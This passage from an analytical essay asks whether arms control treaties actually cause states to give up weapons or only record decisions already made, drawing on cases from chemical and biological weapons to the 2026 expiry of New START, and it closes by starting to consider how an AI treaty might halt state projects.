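The army had to design, build and test special plants before it could destroy sarin safely, and it could do little to hurry that. The long delay therefore doesn't mean that the United States was trying to keep its weapons, and the convention probably didn't make the work go much faster. Biden (2023), in *Statement on Completing the Destruction of the United States Chemical Weapons Stockpile*, called the result the fulfillment of a commitment under the convention, but he also said that the country had been working on it for more than 30 years, which means the work began before the treaty took effect.

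The United States would probably have destroyed most of these weapons without the convention. The secretary of the army called them obsolete, and the 1985 law did not depend on what any other country did. Of the three treaties, this one faced the least resistance in Washington, because it required the destruction of weapons that the military had already decided it did not need.

However, the law covered only the older weapons and did not stop the army from making new ones. In the 1980s the United States was developing binary weapons, in which two less dangerous chemicals combine in flight to form a nerve agent. A country can destroy its old stockpile to make room for a better one, and only the convention permanently banned such replacements. Congress could also have changed its mind about destroying the old weapons as costs and delays grew, but that would have been harder once the country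 had promised 192 other members to finish the work with inspectors present.

The convention probably mattered more outside the United States. An American law could not bind Russia, which declared the world's largest stockpile, roughly 40,000 metric tons. If the United States had been acting under its own law alone, Russia might still have abandoned some weapons as they aged, but it would have had much less reason to pay for destroying them or to let foreigners watch.

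## Whether treaties cause restraint or record it

The United States had begun destroying its chemical weapons years before a treaty required it, so its later compliance is weak evidence that the treaty worked. The same doubt applies to arms control generally, because states tend to join treaties that require what they already meant to do, while states that would find a treaty hard to keep mostly stay out or insist on easier terms. This selection effect makes treaties look more effective than they are.

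### Why good compliance proves little

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) sets out the argument in full. It responds to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Those scholars blamed most violations on vague wording, a lack of means or unexpected social and economic changes, and recommended consultation and technical help over penalties.

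Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the recommendation. They reasoned that states choose their treaties from an enormous number of possible ones, and that governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect somebody to keep breaking, so they settle on terms they can accept. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean that states keep any treaty they sign or that they sign only treaties that are easy to keep, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

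They compare this to a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, then counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds that it makes no more mistakes than a rival that still rehearses. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were shallow. The interim agreement of 1972 froze missile launchers when the United States was building no land-based ones, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Both governments could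 largely comply with these terms by carrying out their existing plans.

A deeper treaty needs a stronger threat of retaliation to enforce it. Downs and colleagues show this with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff. If they agree to cut tariffs, each would gain by cheating while the other complied, but the other would then raise its own tariff for some number of periods. A country complies if it would lose more from this retaliation than it would gain by cheating.

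In the model, each country values a benefit in the next period at 95 percent of the same benefit now. If the treaty is worth one unit per period, a country loses about 1.85 units (0.95 + 0.90) when it goes without the treaty for two periods, and 19 units (0.95 divided by 0.05) when it goes without it forever. Even permanent retaliation therefore deters cheating only if the gain from cheating is less than 19 times the treaty's value in one period. As the tariff cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the treaty's value. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but no amount of retaliation can deter it on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

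The Washington Naval Treaty fits this reasoning fairly well. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced. But these violations concerned the size of new ships, not the scrapping of old ones.

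The INF Treaty is harder for the skeptics to explain, because it required deep cuts but had no provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues answer that the cuts look deep only when compared with what the Soviet Union would have done under its old political system, which no longer existed. Gorbachev's new policies explain why he signed, but they do not show that he would have destroyed the SS-23s without an American promise to destroy missiles too.

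### Nixon gives up biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the treaty that bans them opened for signature. He announced that the United States would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defenses such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons produced by living things.

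In public, Nixon said that the effects of biological weapons could be massive and uncontrollable, and might include epidemics that harmed future generations. A government review that year had also found little military use for them. They act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States could deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheaper than nuclear weapons, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal had good reason to discourage others from developing them.

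Nixon also had domestic political reasons to give up biological weapons. Protesters were objecting to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army site in Utah after a nerve gas test. Giving up biological weapons let him answer some of his critics without losing much military capability. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the wider record that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, which would explain why governments have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones.

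The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. By then the United States had already destroyed its stockpile, so the convention did not end the American program. The prospect of a treaty may have helped a little. Britain had proposed one in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its aims that November in the statement announcing the end of the program. But he did not make his decision conditional on a treaty or on Soviet actions.

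Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and whether a given quantity is legal depends on what it is for. Members had nine months after the convention entered into force to destroy their weapons or convert the material to peaceful uses, and they may not help anyone else acquire such weapons. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the convention provides no inspectors.

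For the United States, the Biological Weapons Convention mostly repeated what Nixon had already ordered. Its main domestic effect was to make his decision harder to reverse. A later president could have revoked Nixon's order with another order, perhaps a secret one. To leave the convention legally, a president has to give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain why. The convention also requires members to prevent anyone in their territory from developing or possessing biological weapons, and Congress made doing so a crime in 1990.

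Nixon's order bound only the United States, so the convention was meant to have its larger effect abroad. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly kept and expanded its own program.

### The laser rifle and the Vienna conference

The American decision on blinding lasers and the treaty came only weeks apart. In the early 1990s the US Army was developing the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser. The Army said it was meant to find and disable enemy gunsights and other optical equipment. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned against it, argued that it could also blind anyone looking through that equipment.

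Sweden and Switzerland had raised the idea of a ban in 1986. In 1994, government experts discussed a draft while preparing for a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. The United States was reluctant at first, but on 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry announced a policy against using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The conference opened in Vienna later that month and adopted a protocol on blinding lasers on 13 October. The Army canceled the laser rifle the same month.

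The treaty talks therefore began before the American policy changed, and negotiators finished the protocol afterward. A legal duty cannot explain the cancellation, because the protocol entered into force only in 1998 and the United States did not join until 2009. The protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their development, and it exempts lasers that blind people incidentally when soldiers aim them at optical equipment. If the Army described its rifle accurately, the protocol might have allowed it.

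The negotiations are a more plausible cause than the treaty's text. They set a date by which Washington had to take a position in front of other governments, and a new laser rifle would have been embarrassing that autumn. But the campaigners were also pressing the Pentagon directly and might have succeeded without a conference. Army budget plans from the summer of 1995 would help settle the question.

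### A statistical test on currency rules

Individual cases cannot show how common the selection effect is. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept this article promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for trade and other current transactions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) analyzed 3,100 observations, each covering one country in one year, from up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997.

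The raw figures make the commitment look very effective. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76 percent (1,326 of 1,746) for countries that had not. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons accounted for differences such as economic growth and foreign reserves, and still found that the commitment made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

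Von Stein noticed that the share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall about four years before they signed, dropping from 70 percent to 31 percent. In those years, they behaved much like countries that had already signed. The Fund encouraged this by generally asking governments to lift their restrictions before making the commitment.

A government's determination to open its economy could explain both why it signed and why it didn't restrict payments, but nobody can measure determination directly. She therefore estimated three equations together, to predict which countries would sign, which signatories would restrict payments, and which non-signatories would. If countries that were more likely to sign than predicted were also less likely than predicted to restrict payments, something unmeasured probably influenced both. The correlation between these two deviations was −0.53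 among signatories, which was unlikely to be chance, and −0.34 among non-signatories, which could have been.

With this correction, the commitment made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. Selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect estimated with the simpler method, depending on the year.

Simmons and Hopkins objected to both the statistics and the reasoning in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They showed that one variable in von Stein's model identified countries that had already signed, which made her estimates unreliable. They also found that most of the gap between her results and the original ones came from other choices, such as how she handled time. When they assumed no hidden selection but kept the rest of her model, the effect in the first year rose only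 from 9.8 to 13.7 percentage points.

Simmons and Hopkins then compared each new signatory with a similar country that had not signed. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a margin of error from 3.9 to 43.1. The margin is wide because there were few pairs. Matching also cannot account for qualities that researchers can't measure, which were von Stein's concern. Simmons and Hopkins tried to reduce this problem by including signs of determination, such as whether a country had opened itself to foreign investment.

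Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, revisited the dispute using a method that allows for unmeasured influences but makes fewer assumptions about their form. They found that countries likely to comply were more likely to accept Article VIII, and that accepting it also changed what they did. This effect on behavior was smaller than Simmons had first reported, but it lasted much longer.

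All three groups found some effect but disagreed about its size and duration. The problem may be smaller for arms control than this dispute suggests, because the Fund deliberately screened countries before they signed, while most arms treaties let a state sign first and disarm afterwards.

### Did the nuclear treaty stop weapons programs?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. The others promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has succeeded in building nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections.

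Selection could explain much of that record. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states that could join regional treaties banning nuclear weapons and found that states with possible reasons to want the bomb, such as a history of military conflict, were less likely to ratify. South Africa built nuclear weapons but dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991.

A second essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why the membership list cannot show whether the treaty caused restraint. Some governments never wanted the bomb and joined because they gave up nothing by doing so and got help with civilian nuclear technology. Others may have wanted it but joined under pressure from allies, and then found a secret program too risky. A country may also join under one government, and a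 later government that regrets the decision cannot expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. All of these countries appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons, and every government has a reason to claim that it never wanted them.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). As CSIS describes their method, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, along with other relevant qualities, then paired members with very similar non-members. Each observation was one country in one year. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

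This is a large difference, and earlier research was divided. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. The new estimate still depends on how well the researchers could measure a government's private wishes. Its attitude to treaties in general is one possible guide, but may be a weak one. *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?* (Lupu 2016) found that trade predicts this attitude most consistently, and a country's interest in trade may reveal little about whether its government wants nuclear weapons.

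Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden influence would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but a smaller one could still account for part of the gap. Because of secrecy, historians also disagree about when some nuclear programs began and ended, and there are so few programs that correcting a handful of dates can change a result. The treaty probably reduced the number of countries that tried to build nuclear weapons, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

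Preventing a program is also different from ending one. A study summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative tracked countries as they started, completed or abandoned nuclear programs. It found that the nonproliferation system discourages countries from starting programs but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. Selection could also produce this pattern, because if the system deters governments with only a mild interest, those that go ahead anyway will be unusually determined.

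### What a treaty can add to a decision

Even a treaty that records an existing decision can change what happens later. Simmons and Hopkins argue that a government may sign in good faith and afterwards face temptations it did not foresee. Because breaking the treaty would hurt its reputation, it will try harder to resist them than a government that promised nothing. Some people support ratification precisely because they want to bind later governments.

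The best evidence that a treaty causes restraint would be a government that wanted a banned weapon, could have built it and held back because of the treaty. American policy after 1969 offers a rough comparison. Nixon gave up biological weapons completely, but he kept the chemical stockpile and promised only not to use lethal chemical weapons first. By 1970 the United States had stopped producing both kinds. No treaty yet banned the production of chemical weapons, and in 1987 the Reagan administration started making them again. It did not return to biological weapons, even though it publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention may explain the difference, but the armed forces had also always thought chemical weapons more useful.

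A treaty can also help a weapons program's domestic opponents. A legislator who has failed to stop a weapon by arguing that it costs too much can argue after a treaty that building it would break the country's word or provoke a rival that has agreed to stop. If this argument matters, some officials or legislators who had supported the weapon should change sides after the treaty and cite the treaty as their reason. If the program ends only because new people take office, or because its old opponents win the argument over cost, the treaty probably contributed little. The dispute over the laser rifle suggests that negotiations can help opponents even before a treaty exists.

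Finally, a treaty can assure a government that its rival will stop too, as the naval treaty did in 1922. A government that needed only this assurance complies willingly, so its behavior afterwards looks the same as if it had never wanted the weapon. Its actions and plans before the agreement distinguish the two cases. Harding was ready to keep building battlecruisers, and Kissinger expected to finish the Montana site, whereas Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

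## Programs that continued in secret or returned after a treaty ended

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons program any country has had. The convention did not end any Soviet program, though for years nobody outside the country could prove this. Other programs have returned openly after a government left a treaty or let it expire. These cases help with the counterfactual test because they show what governments do once a limit is gone.

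### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Soon after signing the convention, Soviet leaders added a second organization, Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons alongside real civilian projects. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and estimated that about 60,000 people had worked in the whole program at its peak. He may have had an interest in exaggerating its size, and Russia has never opened the records needed to check his estimate. But American specialists later saw evidence of the program's scale at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where a plant could have made about 300 tons of anthrax agent within months of an order to prepare for war.

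A biological weapons plant needs fermenters, dryers and microbiologists, as a vaccine factory does, and satellite photographs cannot show what is growing in a fermenter. Even a visitor who found anthrax would have had to argue that it was meant for weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention permits it for peaceful work. Much of the program's production capacity was also held in reserve, so there was less finished material to find.

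The first strong sign that the Soviet biological weapons program had continued came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The US government asked for an explanation in March 1980. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been around the time of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died farther along the same line.

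By then Western governments had learned much more about the program from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad until he defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American leaders raised it privately with Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their specialists visited four sites, where their hosts denied everything. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the program in 1992 and ordered it to stop. That September, Russia agreed to further visits, but these ended within a few years and never included the military laboratories.

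### A radar that satellites could see

The Soviet Union also broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites photographed the structure, many stories high, under construction in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward, but this one was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across a large stretch of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

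The Reagan administration rejected that explanation and kept raising the issue of the radar until it left office. Soviet officials let American congressmen tour the unfinished building in September 1987 and suspended construction the next month. In 1988 the United States said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles until the radar was dismantled. In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union then took it apart.

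The visibility of each violation helps explain why the radar dispute ended in a public admission and the Sverdlovsk dispute in denials. The character of the government does not explain the difference, because the two violations overlapped in time and the same Soviet leaders handled both. Washington could show photographs of the radar to its allies and to Congress, which left only the building's purpose in dispute. On Sverdlovsk, it had intelligence reports and the Soviet claim that tainted meat had caused the outbreak. It accused Moscow publicly but could not prove the accusation, and a formal complaint under the convention would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

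American willingness to apply pressure also mattered. The United States tied the radar to an agreement that Moscow wanted. After Pasechnik's defection it had good evidence about the biological program too, but kept quiet, probably to avoid weakening Gorbachev while other negotiations were going well. The Soviet Union also had more to lose by admitting the biological program. Giving way on Krasnoyarsk meant losing an unfinished radar, whereas an honest account of Biopreparat would have exposed a working program and nearly two decades of lying. Even with photographs and constant pressure, it took six years to get an admission about the radar.

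### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspectors might have uncovered the biological program much earlier, but governments often refuse inspections even when they are keeping their promises. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the access needed to rule out hidden cheating also shows an enemy where to strike. This is their explanation for why rivals don't agree to limit arms, even though an agreement that kept the same balance of power would save both sides money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the lack of agreement, because a government can always open its territory until cheating becomes impossible to hide.

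They set this out in a model with two states, in which state A wants to prevent state B from building a new weapon. In each period, A can either act against B, for example by attacking or by arming itself, or offer B a share of whatever the two are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still try to build the weapon in secret. Each attempt costs something and has some chance of success, and A has some chance of noticing an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded.

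B keeps the agreement if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain. The expected gain is the chance of success multiplied by the value of having the weapon, minus the cost of trying. The expected loss is the reward for complying multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either by catching the attempt or by seeing the finished weapon.

A skilled country needs much closer watching than a less skilled one, even if both want the weapon equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs B 1 unit and succeeds one time in ten, that the weapon would be worth 50 units to B, and that A can offer at most 10 units for compliance. Ignoring the small discount for delay, B expects to gain 4 units by cheating (a tenth of 50, minus 1). To deter B, A therefore needs at least a 40 percent chance of finding out, which means noticing one in three unfinished attempts. If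 B's engineers improve and succeed one time in five, the expected gain rises to 9 units and A has to notice seven in eight unfinished attempts.

If spies and satellites can provide that level of detection, the two states can agree without inspectors. If not, B has to let A's inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that when inspections reveal nothing except compliance, some level of access always makes an agreement possible, however tempting it is to cheat. But inspectors on a military base also learn how strong the base is and how to attack it. Beyond some level of access, A would gain more from using that knowledge than from keeping its word, so B will not allow access beyond that level. In the invented example, if B can safely allow enough access for A to catch 60 percent of attempts, the clumsy country can get an agreement but the skilled one cannot.

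According to Coe and Vaynman, limiting each side to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than banning them, because a few hidden weapons change the balance of power less when each side already has a hundred. A complete ban, such as the INF Treaty's, makes violations easier to recognize but a small amount of cheating more valuable.

### Iraq, the British cupboard and the missile factory

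Coe and Vaynman give Iraq as a case in which the fear of inspectors was justified. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programs and protected Saddam's life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its own people on inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had weapons, and in 2003 the United States went to war over the suspended programs.

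Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces because they would have shown how few supplies it had. The head of the navy ministry called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and his colleagues worried that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. Coe and Vaynman think the powers agreed to limit battleships because spies and journalists could count them without inspections. The powers set no limits on aircraft or soldiers, which a government could draw quickly from civilian factories and the population.

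The same governments changed their minds while negotiating the INF Treaty. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. It later concluded it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see its stealth technology and factories. In the second round, it proposed permanent access to one missile factory on each side, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the design of a permitted one. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided that their military was resisting inspections mainly to cover up waste and incompetence.

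Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races behind these cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. The internal documents show that officials did worry about what inspectors would see. It is harder to tell how much this worry affected their decisions, because an official who dislikes an agreement for some other reason can always object that inspectors are spies. In the INF case, the factories and their secrets hardly changed between the two rounds, and much of what did change was the Soviet leadership. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to a summary by New Books Network (2026), her book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

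The Biological Weapons Convention fits the model badly at first sight. Spies could not reliably find a biological weapons program and there were no inspectors, so the two sides should not have reached an agreement. They probably could because Nixon had already given up these weapons unconditionally. The later attempt to add inspections fits much better. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its defensive research while failing to catch a determined cheat. (Daley makes a similar argument about the monitoring of AI.)

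### A count of treaties without inspectors

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has the right to check what states do. At the next two, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, had no oversight of any kind. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

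The count came from a two-day research event in April 2026, and some of it looks rough. The introduction to the results places the SALT agreements in an era of independent inspection, but the parties to SALT relied on their own satellites. INF inspectors worked for the other party, not for an independent body. The figure of zero for the 2000s also depends on how one counts, because five Central Asian states signed a treaty in 2006 that bans nuclear weapons from their region and requires them to accept international nuclear inspections. The general decline after the 1990s is still real. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, the main American-Russian agreement of the 2000s, had no inspection system of its own.

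An agreement without formal oversight can still work if each side can see what the other is doing, as the Washington Naval Treaty did. The 40 percent therefore includes both treaties that outsiders could easily check and treaties that nobody could check. A program like Biopreparat is likely to stay hidden only under the second kind.

### Missile defense after 2002

The ABM Treaty ended when the United States lawfully withdrew in 2002. President George W. Bush had given six months' notice in December 2001, saying that the country needed a defense against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, the executive branch left this treaty, and the INF Treaty in 2019, because it thought they no longer served the national interest.

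The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. Two days later, officials broke ground for interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska, where the treaty would have allowed no interceptors. Crews installed the first interceptor in July 2004, and by the end of 2017 the United States had 44 of them in Alaska and California.

Unlike Safeguard's interceptors, the new system's carry no nuclear warheads. They destroy a target by hitting it, and the Pentagon built them to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. But the system revived the plan for a national defense, which the treaty had kept the United States from carrying out for 30 years. The plan could return quickly because the treaty had never stopped the research. The Army and its contractors had kept developing land-based interceptors, and one hit a dummy warhead in a test in October 1999.

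Construction at Fort Greely began two days after the withdrawal, which is about as good evidence of the treaty's effect as the stop order in Montana thirty years earlier, a day after the signing. But the treaty held back the government only while it was willing to stay in it. When Bush wanted the interceptors more than the treaty, the treaty delayed him by six months.

Russia responded to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty by declaring on 14 June 2002 that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that had never entered into force. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, one of the best ways to overwhelm a missile defense. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a much larger missile defense, including interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty had forbidden.

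### Intermediate-range missiles after 2019

From 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond the 500 kilometers the treaty allowed. It later said that Russia had deployed the missile. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far. If the accusation was right, as NATO governments came to agree, Russia had secretly resumed developing banned missiles years before the treaty ended with the American withdrawal on 2 August 2019. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001, so inspectors could not settle the dispute by visiting a factory or a base.

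Sixteen days after withdrawing from the INF Treaty, the United States fired a Tomahawk cruise missile more than 500 kilometers from a ground launcher. It could do this quickly because the treaty had required it to destroy its ground-launched Tomahawks but had allowed it to keep the versions on ships and submarines. The factories and crews had kept working, so engineers only had to put the missile back on a ground launcher. The Army took longer to field a usable weapon, and it sent a battery of its new launcher, Typhon, to the Philippines in April 2024.

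In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said the missile was based on the RS-26, which Russia had developed as a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty did not cover. Russia and the United States had both kept the relevant skills in programs the treaty allowed. In August 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe its own moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles.

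Neither government rebuilt the missiles it had destroyed. The Typhon battery carries conventional weapons, whereas the Pershing II and the old ground-launched cruise missile were nuclear. Russia has not brought back the SS-20, and no country has yet built a force comparable to the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union gave up.

### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

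In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says the United States never replied. Trump wanted a treaty that included China. A week after New START expired, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would observe the limits as long as it saw the United States doing so, according to the Associated Press' *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026). Christopher Yeaw, the State Department's senior arms control official, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to do so.

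Reports conflict on whether either side has gone above the limits. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) said on 10 February that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. *State Department Official*, an Antiwar.com article about Yeaw's remarks, found no sign that either country had increased its deployments. For Semafor's claim to be true, the Navy would have had to work very quickly. Under the treaty it had sealed four of the 24 launch tubes on each submarine and removed some internal parts, and The War Zone's *What the sunset of key U.S.-Russia nuclear deal could mean* says the effort needed to reopen them is not publicly known. The Navy may well have started preparing by February, but it is doubtful that submarines were already at sea with extra missiles five days after the treaty ended.

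The United States could add many weapons without building new missiles or submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* counts 12 submarines in operation at a time, carrying 240 missiles and around 1,000 warheads, or about four per missile. Reopening four tubes on each submarine would make room for 48 more missiles, which would carry about 200 warheads at the same loading. According to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, the Air Force says it could also put several warheads on its land-based missiles and make all its B-52 bombers able to carry nuclear weapons again. Congress has authorized the change to the bombers but has not required it.

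The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, told senators that Russia could quickly get ahead in loading warheads if the United States started to expand. Russia's deployed warheads were already increasing before the treaty expired. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*, a news report on estimates by the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, gives Russia 1,796 in January 2026, up from 1,588 in 2022, while the United States stayed at about 1,770. Both totals are above the treaty's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead, however many it could carry. But in 2024 the US government thought that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit for part of the year.

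Negotiations for a replacement had not begun by the autumn. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China still refuses to discuss reductions because its arsenal of roughly 620 warheads is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

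If both countries still have close to 1,550 deployed warheads in a few years, either the treaty restrained them less than its supporters thought, or the fear of starting an arms race restrained them after it ended. Cost and factory capacity could also explain a slow buildup, so the first year is a poor guide to how much the treaty mattered.

### What remains when a program has ended

| Program | When the legal limit ended | What followed | What had survived |
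|---|---|---|---|
| American national missile defense | June 2002 | Construction after two days, first interceptor after 25 months | Research and testing |
| American intermediate-range missiles | August 2019 | Test after 16 days, first overseas deployment after almost five years | The Tomahawk on ships and submarines |
| Russian intermediate-range missiles | August 2019 | One type already deployed, according to NATO; another used in 2024 | Work on missiles of other ranges |
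| Extra American and Russian warheads | February 2026 | Conflicting reports | Stored warheads and unused space on missiles |

None of these programs had to start from nothing. In each case the treaty had banned a use or a deployment but left related work legal, so people who understood the technology still had jobs in it. A test could then follow within weeks, but getting a weapon into service took years. That delay is the most useful result of destroying and dismantling weapons, because a rival can see the work and respond. The delay is much less useful if the work is hard to see.

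Surviving knowledge does not bring a program back by itself. Orion's engineers published their designs, and physicists could resume the work today, but no government has wanted to pay for the ship. Iraq is harder to classify because it had kept the people who could rebuild its weapons and planned to start again once sanctions ended. Its programs were over by the definition used for Orion and Safeguard, since work had stopped. But the American government cared more about how soon Iraq could resume, so the halt was only partly reassuring.

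Asking how long a program would take to restart, and whether anyone would notice, is therefore more informative than asking whether it has ended. Restarting Safeguard would take many years, and others would certainly notice, because the United States would have to build large radars and dig silos in the open. Nobody outside Russia can say how long the Soviet biological program would take to restart or whether anyone would notice. Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992, but since 2021 the State Department has judged that Russia has an offensive program, which Russia denies, and no foreign inspector has been inside the military laboratories.

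## How an AI treaty would stop a government project

Inspectors watched Soviet crews blow up SS-20 missiles, but they could not confirm that a government had destroyed an AI model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and a government that agreed to delete one could secretly keep a copy. The main proposals for an AI treaty therefore try to prevent new models rather than destroy old ones, mostly by controlling the computer chips that developers need.

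### What counts as state AI development

A government can take part in AI development by running a project with its own staff and data centers, directing the work of a private laboratory, or having its armed forces build AI for military use. It can end its own project with an order or a budget cut, but it needs legal power to make a company stop.

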